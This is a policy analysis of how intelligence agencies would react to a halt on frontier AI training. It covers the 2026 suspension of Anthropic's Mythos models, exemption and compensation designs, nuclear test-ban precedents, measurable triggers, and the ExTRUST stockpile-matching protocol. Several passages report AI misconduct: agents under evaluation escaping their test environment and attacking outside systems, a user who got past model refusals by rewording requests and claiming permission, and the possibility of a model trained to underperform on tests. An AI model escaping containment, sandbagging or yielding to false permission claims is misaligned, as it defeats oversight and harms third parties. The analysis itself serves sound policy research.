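American agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back. Semafor reports that the 26 June list included government agencies and major companies, but it is unclear whether the NSA was one of them. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was returning to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". That description would fit the NSA's red teams better than its foreign hacking operations, which were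 reportedly also exploring Mythos.

No agency is publicly known to have lobbied for or against the order. The public pressure came from the security industry. On 14 June more than 80 executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, and the number of signatories later passed 100. They argued that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that taking it from defenders helped America's adversaries. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took part in the Commerce Department's talks with Anthropic, but it is not known whether he argued for the agencies' access.

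The agencies' silence is weak evidence that they accepted the order. They could have complained in private, and they had little to lose in so short a time. At the rates in the earlier stockpile example, an agency without any model for nineteen days would end up with about nine fewer exploits. The shortfall would have been smaller for an agency that kept Mythos Preview.

### How far this resembled a halt

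The order suspended access to the two models but left Anthropic free to train its next one. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that night that the "pause" AI safety experts had long called for might have come, unexpectedly, from the White House, but those experts wanted a pause in development. No other government had agreed to anything, and China's intelligence services gave nothing up because Anthropic already barred users inside China.

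The case shows how quickly a government can cut off its own intelligence agencies when a developer controls access to the model. Nobody needed the NSA's consent. Lutnick sent one letter, and Anthropic disabled both models that night.

A second order of the same kind might not affect the NSA at all. Export controls apply to foreigners, so they affect an American agency only when the developer can't tell its foreign users from its American ones. Developers now have a strong reason to learn to tell them apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, and advises companies to work out which foreign nationals can reach such models, directly or through other software. A developer with good nationality checks could obey the next order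 in full without cutting off the NSA.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June already worked somewhat like that, restoring Mythos 5 to a list of chosen American organisations but not to foreign governments or companies. Even if the NSA was on the list, its stockpile would have gained little, because many of the companies on the list look for flaws and fix them.

No written rule defined what would trigger the order. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market had not exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The official did not explain how to measure that level. Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on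 technical facts.

### Anthropic's own delay in November

Five months later, Anthropic slowed its own AI development without being ordered to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The new January start was meant to leave time for work on security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

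The postponed pretraining is a short halt by a single company, and smaller experiments continue. Agencies keep every model they have and may get the next one a few weeks late. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. An agency would have no reason to fight such a small halt, so its acceptance would be weak evidence of how it would treat a long one.

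The stop on general releases could even give agencies an advantage, because Anthropic can still give new models to selected users, as it did with Mythos Preview. In June the company had promised designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If it kept that promise, those partners could use the new models while the public waited. It is unclear whether any intelligence agency did so in November.

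### Whether agencies always get the model back

The events of 2026 can support the view that an agency will always recover a model it finds useful. President Trump's February order to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), did not keep Mythos out of the NSA. By April, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that the tools threatened national security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had told its contractors to purge Anthropic's products, then within a month told them they could ignore the instruction for now. After the June order, government agencies were on the first list for restored access.

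Events that year also support the opposite view, that political leaders can overrule the agencies when they want to. The Washington Examiner's account of the Friday meetings names the president, his chief of staff and the treasury secretary, but nobody from the NSA. Analysts at the agency lost a model they were using because of a decision that was not about them. The restored access was also conditional, as Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" in his letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

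The June suspension is better evidence for the second view, because the NSA did lose access. If the NSA was on the list, it regained access the same week as everyone else, which required no special influence. The NSA's use of Mythos in the spring, despite the president's order, is better evidence for the first view. Leaders can probably cut an agency off for a few weeks, but it is much less certain that they would do so for a year while the agency told them every month what it was missing.

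A treaty might strengthen their resolve. In June, Lutnick could restore access to Mythos 5 with a single letter, and no foreign government could accuse him of breaking a promise. If the United States and China had agreed to keep such models from their intelligence agencies, restoring the NSA's access would give China a reason to restore the MSS's. A president would then have to weigh the NSA's complaints against the loss of the whole agreement.

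## Exempting or compensating the agencies

A president will find it easier to keep a halt in place if the agencies have little to complain about. The people who draft the halt could exempt them from it, let them keep their present models while training stops, or pay them for what they lose. Each design has to pass three tests:

1. Does the halt still stop what its drafters wanted to stop?
2. Do the agencies keep what they would fight for?
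3. Can other states check compliance?

Whether a halt can exempt intelligence agencies depends on what its drafters want to prevent. Rep. Sara Jacobs complains in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A halt meant to prevent that has to cover the agencies, because an agency's copy of a model could break out too. If the aim is instead to keep hacking tools from criminals, the halt can exempt the agencies as long as they don't leak the tools.

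### Exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, though it contains no general halt. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage, says the exemption applies to private companies as well as public bodies. The recital also covers systems with both civilian and national-security uses. If a developer sells a system to hospitals and a spy agency also uses it, the Act applies to the sale to hospitals but not to the agency's use.

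The recital's main reason for the exemption is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, so European lawmakers had little choice. Governments negotiating a halt could choose to include their intelligence agencies, since a state can agree to limit its own. The EU exemption may also be narrower than it looks. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, a future court ruling could bring it into line with earlier case law, and national security is hard to separate from public security.

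The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI in 2024 with a broader exemption. Under Article 3, a country "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes all national defence and most research and development on systems not yet in use, which would include training. A training halt that borrowed these clauses would exempt the training it was meant to stop.

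### Bills before the US Congress

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill had not become law by December. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone build a cyber weapon. The definition excludes risk from any "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

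The secretary therefore could not suspend a model because of what the NSA lawfully did with it. If the danger came from other users, the secretary could suspend the model. An order can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, so the secretary would have to decide whether to include the NSA. A model the NSA trained for itself would probably fall outside the bill, which covers models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. An order also binds people who knowingly join the developer in the suspended activity, but American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a law does not include the federal government.

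The public might not know that the NSA had a model. Developers normally have to publish a report when they release a model, but if they deploy it under "confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security", they may delay publishing the report, provided they send it to a Commerce Department official.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. An agency that had lost a model could therefore argue for its return about every three months. These orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick relied on export controls in June, and a future secretary could argue that foreign military use is a different ground from catastrophic risk.

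By December, three proposals were stronger than most earlier bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs sponsors. All three would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An agency that received the model early for testing, as the June executive order allows, might then be using a model the public never gets. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a training halt because it would let officials limit how fast a company's models grow in ability. That would delay the agencies' next model, though most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

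Neither Jacobs's announcement nor the comparison mentions defence or intelligence use. If the final laws don't mention it either, they will probably affect the agencies only through their suppliers. A rule for companies can stop Anthropic from supplying the NSA, but it can't easily stop the NSA from running a copy it already has. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow their models, and would make the firms build the technical means to do so. This bill has the same gap, because a switch on a firm's own computers would not affect a copy on a classified server.

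Meanwhile, the White House is making the agencies more dependent on AI. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs the national-security agencies to adopt it faster, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). The more work they move onto AI models before Congress passes a law, the harder they will fight for an exemption.

### Two rivals with the same exemption

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training more capable models, except for national security, and each exempts one laboratory that works for its intelligence agencies. Even if every other laboratory in both countries stops, one exempt laboratory is enough to build a model better than the current best, and the best model is the most dangerous. The idle laboratories' chips and staff can also move to the exempt ones. If the exemption is worded like the AI Act's, an exempt laboratory could be a private company under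 contract.

The agencies' hackers would benefit greatly, since an exempt agency can build up far more exploits than it could without a halt, but their defenders would do worse. Harrow would have to search Courier for flaws with an old model while the MSS used a new one, and the same would be true of every other American product the NSA has to protect. Agencies that both hack and defend might therefore want their main software suppliers exempted too, which would shrink the halt further.

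Neither country could check what the other was doing. A Chinese official who knew that an exempt data centre existed in Virginia could not tell whether it was training a specialised bug-finder or a far more general system. American officials would have the same trouble with a site outside Shanghai. Each side would have to plan for the worst, so it would train as fast as it could.

A halt that exempted the agencies would still keep new models from most criminals and smaller states until one leaked, and both governments might find that worthwhile. But the NSA has already lost control of its hacking tools to the Shadow Brokers, and Trenchant lost some to its own general manager.

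### An exemption with a declaration

Nuclear inspections have a stricter kind of exemption. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, which check that they don't turn civilian material into bombs. The model agreement (INFCIRC/153) of the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, covers material in "all peaceful nuclear activities". But some military uses are also legal, mainly reactors that power submarines, and navies don't want inspectors on board.

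Paragraph 14, as quoted by VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, applies when a state "intends to exercise its discretion to use nuclear material" for such a purpose. The state must make an arrangement with the IAEA and promise not to use the material in weapons. It must also report the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection, and inspections resume once the material returns to peaceful use. In exchange, the IAEA's consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". VCDNP notes that the agency's director general had proposed that its board approve each case, but the final text requires only the agency's agreement to the arrangements.

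An AI treaty could copy this. The United States would declare that the NSA was running a restricted model on, say, 5,000 chips until a given date, and promise not to train a successor on them. China would learn the size of the programme but not its targets or exploits. If satellite pictures and electricity use suggested 50,000 chips, China would have grounds to complain.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because uranium in a submarine can't also be in a bomb, but an agency can copy a model and still have the original. The declaration wouldn't cover a second copy in an office building, so it would limit training much better than use.

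Paragraph 14 also offers little precedent, because no country put such an arrangement into practice in the half-century after the IAEA approved the model agreement. The United States and China would have to accept the AI version for it to matter, but as recognised nuclear powers they never had to accept inspections of all their civilian nuclear material.

Published drafts of an agreement to halt AI cover training more fully than spying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent superhuman AI, released a detailed draft in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power that anyone may use for training, and track AI chips to enforce the limit. Such limits can work only if they cover government computers, since a government could hide a forbidden training run in one exempt data centre. The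 draft would preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, but it leaves open how negotiators would treat a model that can break into most networks.

### Keeping existing models

A training halt that lets agencies keep the models they have asks much less of them, especially if it binds their rivals too.

The halt might come too late, though. If it is triggered by a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, that model will already exist, and the agencies will keep it. The halt would prevent worse abilities, but not the one that alarmed people. Drafters who want to prevent a particular ability have to halt training before models reach it.

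An agency can also improve its results without training a new model. It can let its existing model run for longer, connect it to better tools, or have many copies divide up the work, as Anthropic did with its 45 cooperating agents. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on specialised material. An agency with a large stockpile can use its own exploits and the records of which ones worked, which are excellent training material that nobody else has.

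Drafters would therefore have to decide whether fine-tuning counts as training. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counts the computing power that developers use for fine-tuning, and a suspension would normally extend to fine-tuned versions of a suspended model. A treaty could use the same rule. But fine-tuning needs so few chips that foreign monitors would probably miss it. An agency would also object more to a ban on fine-tuning than to losing a model it has never used.

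Large training runs are easier to check, although permitted use could conceal some training because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while small groups of chips can answer users' requests independently. Monitors might be able to tell the two apart if they could measure the traffic between chips. This is harder with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, because much of that work is running the model. Limiting the number of chips at each declared site would help, but an agency with heavy legitimate use would ask for a high limit.

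### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Suspending access to a model doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle". The Chinese model Kimi 2.5 came out in late January 2026, roughly two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found it competitive with both on structured hacking tasks. Uren also describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from the two American models. He often gave them only vague instructions, and they worked out much of the rest. In more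 than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and said he had permission. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

This is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires a leading model, but weaker evidence about zero-days, because the same evaluation found Kimi 2.5 worse than the American models at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Uren is also arguing against export bans and strict safeguards, which leave Chinese developers free to train new models. A training halt that bound those developers could hold back the next open-weight model, though it would not affect models already released.

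If only American companies stopped training, the NSA would lose its advantage in about half a year, because that is how far Chinese models trail American ones. An open-weight Chinese model might then match the one the NSA was using, and might surpass it a few months later. The NSA could download the Chinese model, but it would then be searching for secret flaws with software from its main rival. An agency would therefore have good reason to oppose an American-only halt even if it kept every model it had.

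If China stopped as well, the two sides would still disagree about when each should stop. Suppose China is six months behind. The NSA would prefer a halt that begins on the same day in both countries, because that would preserve the American lead for as long as the halt lasted. The MSS would prefer one that begins when each country's models reach the same level, because Chinese developers could then train for another six months and catch up.

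The United States and China might agree to a common level of AI hacking ability if neither country published the weights of models near that level. China would catch up, but criminals and smaller states would not get the models for free. Chinese companies that attract customers by publishing their models would object, as would countries that build on those models. The NSA would lose its lead over China but share a lead with it over everyone else. It might accept that if it expected China to catch up anyway.

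### The 1963 test ban

Governments have made concessions to win their security establishments' consent before, when they negotiated limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban all tests. Monitors could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from abroad, but they might mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In August 1963 the three countries gave up on a complete ban and signed one that covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but left underground tests legal.

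The American military chiefs supported the treaty on four conditions, which became known as safeguards. They wanted an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could keep their scientists, the means to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and better equipment for detecting violations. President Kennedy promised the Senate all four, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

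The treaty stopped the three countries from spreading fallout with atmospheric tests, which was the public's main worry. It did very little to slow weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing it. The military kept what it would have fought for, and each side could detect most violations from outside, largely because the negotiators had left whatever was hard to detect out of the ban.

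A training halt that lets agencies keep their models makes a similar trade, since foreigners have some chance of detecting training but would probably miss the retained models. The agencies would then put more effort into whatever was still legal, as the weapons laboratories did with underground testing after the 1963 treaty. That treaty suggests that such a bargain can be ratified and last for decades, but also that most of the competition may continue.

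### Stockpile stewardship and the 1999 vote

The United States stopped underground testing as well in 1992, so its weapons laboratories had to vouch for warheads without exploding any. In 1993 Congress established the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which paid the laboratories to develop other methods, including supercomputer simulations, a giant laser and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The planned cost was about $4.5 billion a year.

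In 1995 President Clinton decided to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the laboratory directors agreed because of this programme. He also promised that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify a crucial type of warhead. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Days earlier, the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had testified that the stockpile stewardship program was making progress, but they would not promise that it could replace nuclear tests, because some of its main tools were years from completion. Opponents also doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions.

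The payment had not failed completely. The military chiefs supported the treaty. Republican leaders had brought it to a vote after only a few days of hearings, and 62 senators had signed a letter asking for a delay. But the directors' uncertainty gave opponents a respectable reason to vote no. Nobody could be sure in 1999 that the replacement for explosive testing would work, but it did. In the two decades after the vote, the United States held no explosive tests, and officials kept certifying the warheads every year.

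An intelligence agency would be in the directors' position if Congress asked it to give up its models in return for money to hire human researchers. Its leaders could honestly say they did not know whether the researchers would be enough. If the government wanted their support, it would do better to build the replacement first and let the agency try it.

### What money can replace

Warheads are much easier to maintain than a stockpile of exploits. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found that most types of plutonium core in American warheads should last more than a century, and the laboratories can replace most other parts. But an outsider can disable an exploit by fixing a few lines of code, and even before AI, exploits lasted about seven years on average. Compensating the agencies would therefore mean paying for a continual supply of new exploits.

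The cost depends on how quickly exploits are lost. The table estimates what it would take to maintain a stockpile of 100 exploits without AI. The estimates use a former White House official's price of $750,000 to $1 million for a good bug, and assume that one skilled person needs six to eighteen months to make each exploit.

| Situation | Loss rate | Replacements a year | Annual cost if bought | Skilled people needed |
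|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.145 | 15 | $11–15 million | 7–22 |
| Higher estimate for companies with Mythos | 0.58 | 58 | $44–58 million | 29–87 |
| Invented example in which everyone has AI | 2 | 200 | $150–200 million | 100–300 |

Even the largest sum is less than 5% of what stewardship was supposed to cost. The constraint is people, because at most a few hundred in the world can do this work well. At the highest loss rate, the NSA might need nearly all of them, and the MSS would be trying to hire them too. Beyond a certain point, more money would mostly push up prices.

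Compensating an agency for going without AI is therefore practical only when its exploits last a long time. They last longest when software makers lose their models too, which leaves the public most exposed. If the makers keep their models, the agency needs far more compensation than the market can supply. A training halt avoids much of this problem because the agency keeps a model that can find replacement exploits.

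Governments could also offer money to patch and harden classified networks. That would please the agencies' defenders without adding to anyone's stockpile, but the hackers would get little from it. A paid role in catching foreign violations, like the fourth safeguard of 1963, would suit the hackers better. The worst option would be the backdoors that Green fears, which the agencies might gladly accept in place of a model.

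Two of the nuclear promises would be risky to copy. The military chiefs of 1963 wanted to be able to resume atmospheric tests quickly. An agency under an access suspension would likewise ask to keep a sealed copy of its model in case the rival cheated, but the rival could not be sure that the copy stayed sealed. Clinton's promise about withdrawal would be even riskier. Exploits stop working over time, so if the NSA's director had to certify every year that the agency could still get into its most important targets, the director would eventually have to refuse, and that honest refusal could end the halt.

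## Triggers that can be checked without revealing a stockpile

Even if the agencies accept a halt, it needs a measurable trigger, and a model's ability to find zero-days is hard to measure. If graders test the model on flaws that are already public, they learn little about whether it can find new ones. If they test it on current software, it may find real zero-days, which the graders would then hold. An agency could grade the model against its own stockpile, but the score would reveal something about the stockpile.

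A tester can quickly build up a stockpile of its own, as Anthropic has. Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser, and when Anthropic first described the results, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs nobody will fix, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. The company probably knows of more unpatched flaws than the dozens Healey thought the NSA held in 2016, though a bug in an obscure library is worth far less than a working iPhone exploit.

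Artificial targets don't fully prevent this. For *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built practice networks at Fudan University in Shanghai and let AI systems attack them. The systems also found flaws that the researchers had not meant to test, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written at the American standards agency NIST, mentions a worse case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment, then attacked other organisations' systems.

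A workable trigger has to detect the danger that worries the halt's drafters without exposing the agencies' secrets, and rivals have to be able to trust the result.

### Patched flaws and purpose-built targets

In the simplest design, graders have the model look for flaws that software makers have already fixed. The graders know the answers, and nobody learns a new secret. The model's training data may include descriptions of the flaws, so graders should use only flaws published after that data ends. If a model's training data ends in September 2025, it can't contain Harrow's November patch for Courier. Graders can give the model the October version, cut off its internet access and see whether it finds the missing check. Each new model needs fresh flaws, and makers now publish plenty.

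A fixed set of test problems soon becomes too easy to distinguish between models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one British government test suite. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the two models looked similar on several benchmarks because both scored near the maximum, although the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. Graders using those benchmarks would have missed the difference that a trigger for a halt is supposed to detect.

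Purpose-built networks are harder to exhaust. The Fudan range has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, plus eight imitation company networks with 156 machines. In June 2026 the best system, GPT-5.5, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. If a treaty set the trigger at a quarter of the web tasks, GPT-5.5 would meet it only with the more specific hints. The drafters would therefore have to specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts as well as the score.

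This design protects secrecy well, and rivals can check it. Working from a Chinese university, Liu and colleagues tested an American company's model and published their set-up so that others could repeat the work. They needed no help from an intelligence agency, but they needed access to the model. A halt matters most for models that are not yet public, so developers would have to give foreign testers access to them. A developer could also train a model to do badly on anything that looks like the test.

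It is harder to tell whether a score on practice targets predicts danger to real ones. Lbath and colleagues say that benchmark scores don't show what a system has achieved on real software. An agency's best exploits attack code that experts have searched for years, and few practice targets are that difficult.

### Autonomous attacks and help for novices

A trigger could be based on whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself, regardless of expert discovery. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on two ranges, where the model starts with a foothold in a small, undefended company network and has to plan and complete the attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The Fudan range also has decoy machines and active defences, and the systems tested there often set off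 the decoys or left traces.

This trigger would catch a model that attacks at a scale no human team could match, or that escapes from its developer. Agencies would have less to lose, because their experts could keep using models that are good at finding flaws but can't yet run an attack alone. Allowing those models is also the trigger's weakness. In June 2026 the best system on the Fudan range failed most tasks, while Anthropic's models were already finding thousands of real flaws, so a trigger set at completing half the range's tasks would have let the NSA and the MSS keep filling their stockpiles.

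Drafters could not fix this by counting autonomous *discovery* as an attack, either. Lbath and colleagues rate AI systems on a scale from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without human help. They found that agents had reached A4 for discovering real vulnerabilities by October 2025, and that open-weight models followed within months. A trigger at A4 would come too late, because nobody can recall the open-weight models that have already reached it.

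Measuring how much a model helps novices requires a trial with people. Testers could give 100 people with no hacking experience the same practice network and let half of them use the model. With 50 people in each group, the trial would probably detect a rise in success from 5% to 25% but usually miss a rise from 5% to 10%. The participants should use a version without safeguards, because a thief who copied the model could remove them. Each country could repeat the trial with its own citizens, and no agency would have to reveal a flaw. The strongest agencies might like this trigger, since they would rather keep criminals from getting tools that help novices hack. But the trial could miss a model that is extremely useful to experts if novices still struggle with it.

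### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments the model trains on. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Monitors don't need to see a model to estimate the most compute a site could have used. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days, they could do about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so a limit of 10²⁶ would rule out running them all on one model for that long. This check requires no hacking test, so it doesn't uncover zero-days or reveal what is in a stockpile. Rivals can trust this design more than any of the others, as long as the limit also covers classified sites.

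But compute is a poor guide to hacking ability. The early and April versions of Mythos Preview differed greatly in their ability to develop exploits, and if the later version needed only a little more training, almost any compute limit would allow both or block both. Training methods also improve. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to have the same effect. The lower limit would also block many models that are poor at hacking.

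Drafters could use a limit on training compute as a backstop. They could find the least compute anyone has used to train a model that scores too high on a hacking test, and set the limit below that. They would still need to run the hacking test occasionally, but monitors could enforce the limit between tests.

### Disclosing what the tests find

If practice targets are too easy and compute is too crude a measure, graders may have to test the model on real software. A treaty could then require them to report every flaw the model finds to the software's maker by a fixed deadline, perhaps seven days after confirming it. The graders could not build up a stockpile, and each test would leave the software safer.

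Anthropic already runs a ledger that could help enforce such a rule. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the full details by a standard formula. Nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but anyone who later sees the details can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the maintainer, and names the project and type of bug when the disclosure window closes. Withdrawn entries stay visible. In November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic notes that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Under a treaty, an outside body would therefore have to record the dates.

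A ledger can't reveal a flaw that the tester never entered, but planted flaws might help inspectors catch such omissions. Inspectors could secretly add 20 flaws to the copies of the software that the model will search, then check that the tester reports every planted flaw the model finds. If the model finds all 20 and the tester hides a random tenth of the model's finds, the chance that the tester hides at least one planted flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A clever tester would hide only the most valuable finds, so some of the planted flaws would have to look valuable. Nobody has tried this for an AI halt or built such a disclosure rule into one.

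A strict deadline would also conflict with the patching backlog. At the error rate the outside firms found, if Anthropic had sent out every candidate on its November list unchecked, maintainers would have received about 2,200 false alarms, along with more real flaws than they could fix. A trigger doesn't need a search that large. Graders should be able to measure the model's ability by limiting it to a few products and a few days.

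The agencies would object because any test might make some of their exploits useless. The NSA could ask for Courier to be left out, but the request would reveal where to look. China's rules complicate this further because a maker that sells there would have to pass the report to the ministry within two days.

### Comparing stockpiles without showing them

Two states may secretly hold the same flaw, each leaving its own hospitals open to attack to keep an advantage that the other also has. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let states find shared flaws without revealing the rest of their stockpiles to each other.

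Each state first has to describe its flaws in a standard way. An ExTRUST entry gives the class of weakness (from a public list), the product (from a public catalogue) and the name of the function that contains the flaw. The NSA's entry for Courier might be "buffer overflow, Courier 4.2, *receive_name*". A formula turns each entry into a hash, so identical descriptions produce identical hashes.

The states can't safely publish the hashes and look for matches, because the descriptions are too easy to guess. If Courier has 20,000 functions and the public list has about 500 weakness classes, there are only about 10 million possible entries. China could hash them all on an ordinary computer and check, without being detected, whether any appeared on the American list. Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype that stored hashes on a shared blockchain, and rejected it mainly because entries could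 be guessed this way.

Their preferred version uses multi-party computation, a way for several parties to calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. They write the calculation as a circuit of simple logical operations and encrypt the values that pass through it. Their computers can then work through the circuit together without learning the values. The ExTRUST circuit works like this:

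1. Each state sorts its hashes and adds random dummy entries until its list reaches an agreed length, which hides how many flaws it has.
2. It attaches two random keys to each entry, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
3. The circuit merges the lists into one sorted list, so that identical hashes end up next to each other.
4. It compares neighbours and selects the "match" key for identical entries and the "no match" key for the others.
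5. It shuffles the selected keys and shows them to everyone.

Only the state that made a key knows what it means, so each state learns which of its own flaws another state also has. When three or more states take part, it doesn't learn which other state has them. The protocol stays secure even if all the other participants cheat.

The method for choosing the list length leaks a little information. The states first calculate the size of the largest stockpile, so if only two take part, the one with the smaller stockpile learns exactly how many flaws the other has. They could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a generous round number for the length.

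After a match, the states themselves decide whether to disclose the flaw. Reinhold and colleagues expect a state to consider disclosure because a shared flaw is less useful as a weapon and more dangerous at home. That's plausible, but a match could also push each state to use its exploit more before the other reports the flaw.

Speed is not much of an obstacle. The table gives running times in minutes for lists of different lengths.

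| Flaws per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

Reinhold and colleagues made these estimates by running a random circuit of the right size on five servers with a simulated long-distance connection. They did not run the full system on real stockpiles. Even eight hours would be fine for a weekly comparison between states.

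### Two states with five flaws each

Suppose the NSA and the MSS each hold five flaws, and three of them are the same.

| Flaw | American entry | Chinese entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's missing length check | Overflow, *receive_name* | Overflow, *receive_name* | Match |
| A login bypass in a mail server | Login bypass, *check_user* | Withheld | No match |
| An oversized packet in a VPN program | Overflow, *copy_packet* | Arithmetic error, *read_length* | No match |
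| Two flaws that only the NSA holds | Both entered | None | No match |
| Two flaws that only the MSS holds | None | Both entered | No match |

ExTRUST finds one of the three shared flaws. It misses the mail-server flaw because China replaced it with a dummy entry. This means China doesn't find out that the NSA has the flaw too. But China may well accept that drawback for its best exploits, and ExTRUST can't make it enter them.

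The VPN flaw went unmatched because one analyst named the function where the overflow happens and the other named the function that miscalculates the length. Both descriptions are honest and reasonable. Shorter descriptions would produce fewer misses but more false matches, in which a state wrongly concludes that a rival also has its flaw. Reinhold and colleagues prefer misses, because states would soon abandon a system that made them give up unique exploits. They suggest testing whether experts describe the same flaw identically, and the system's value depends on the result.

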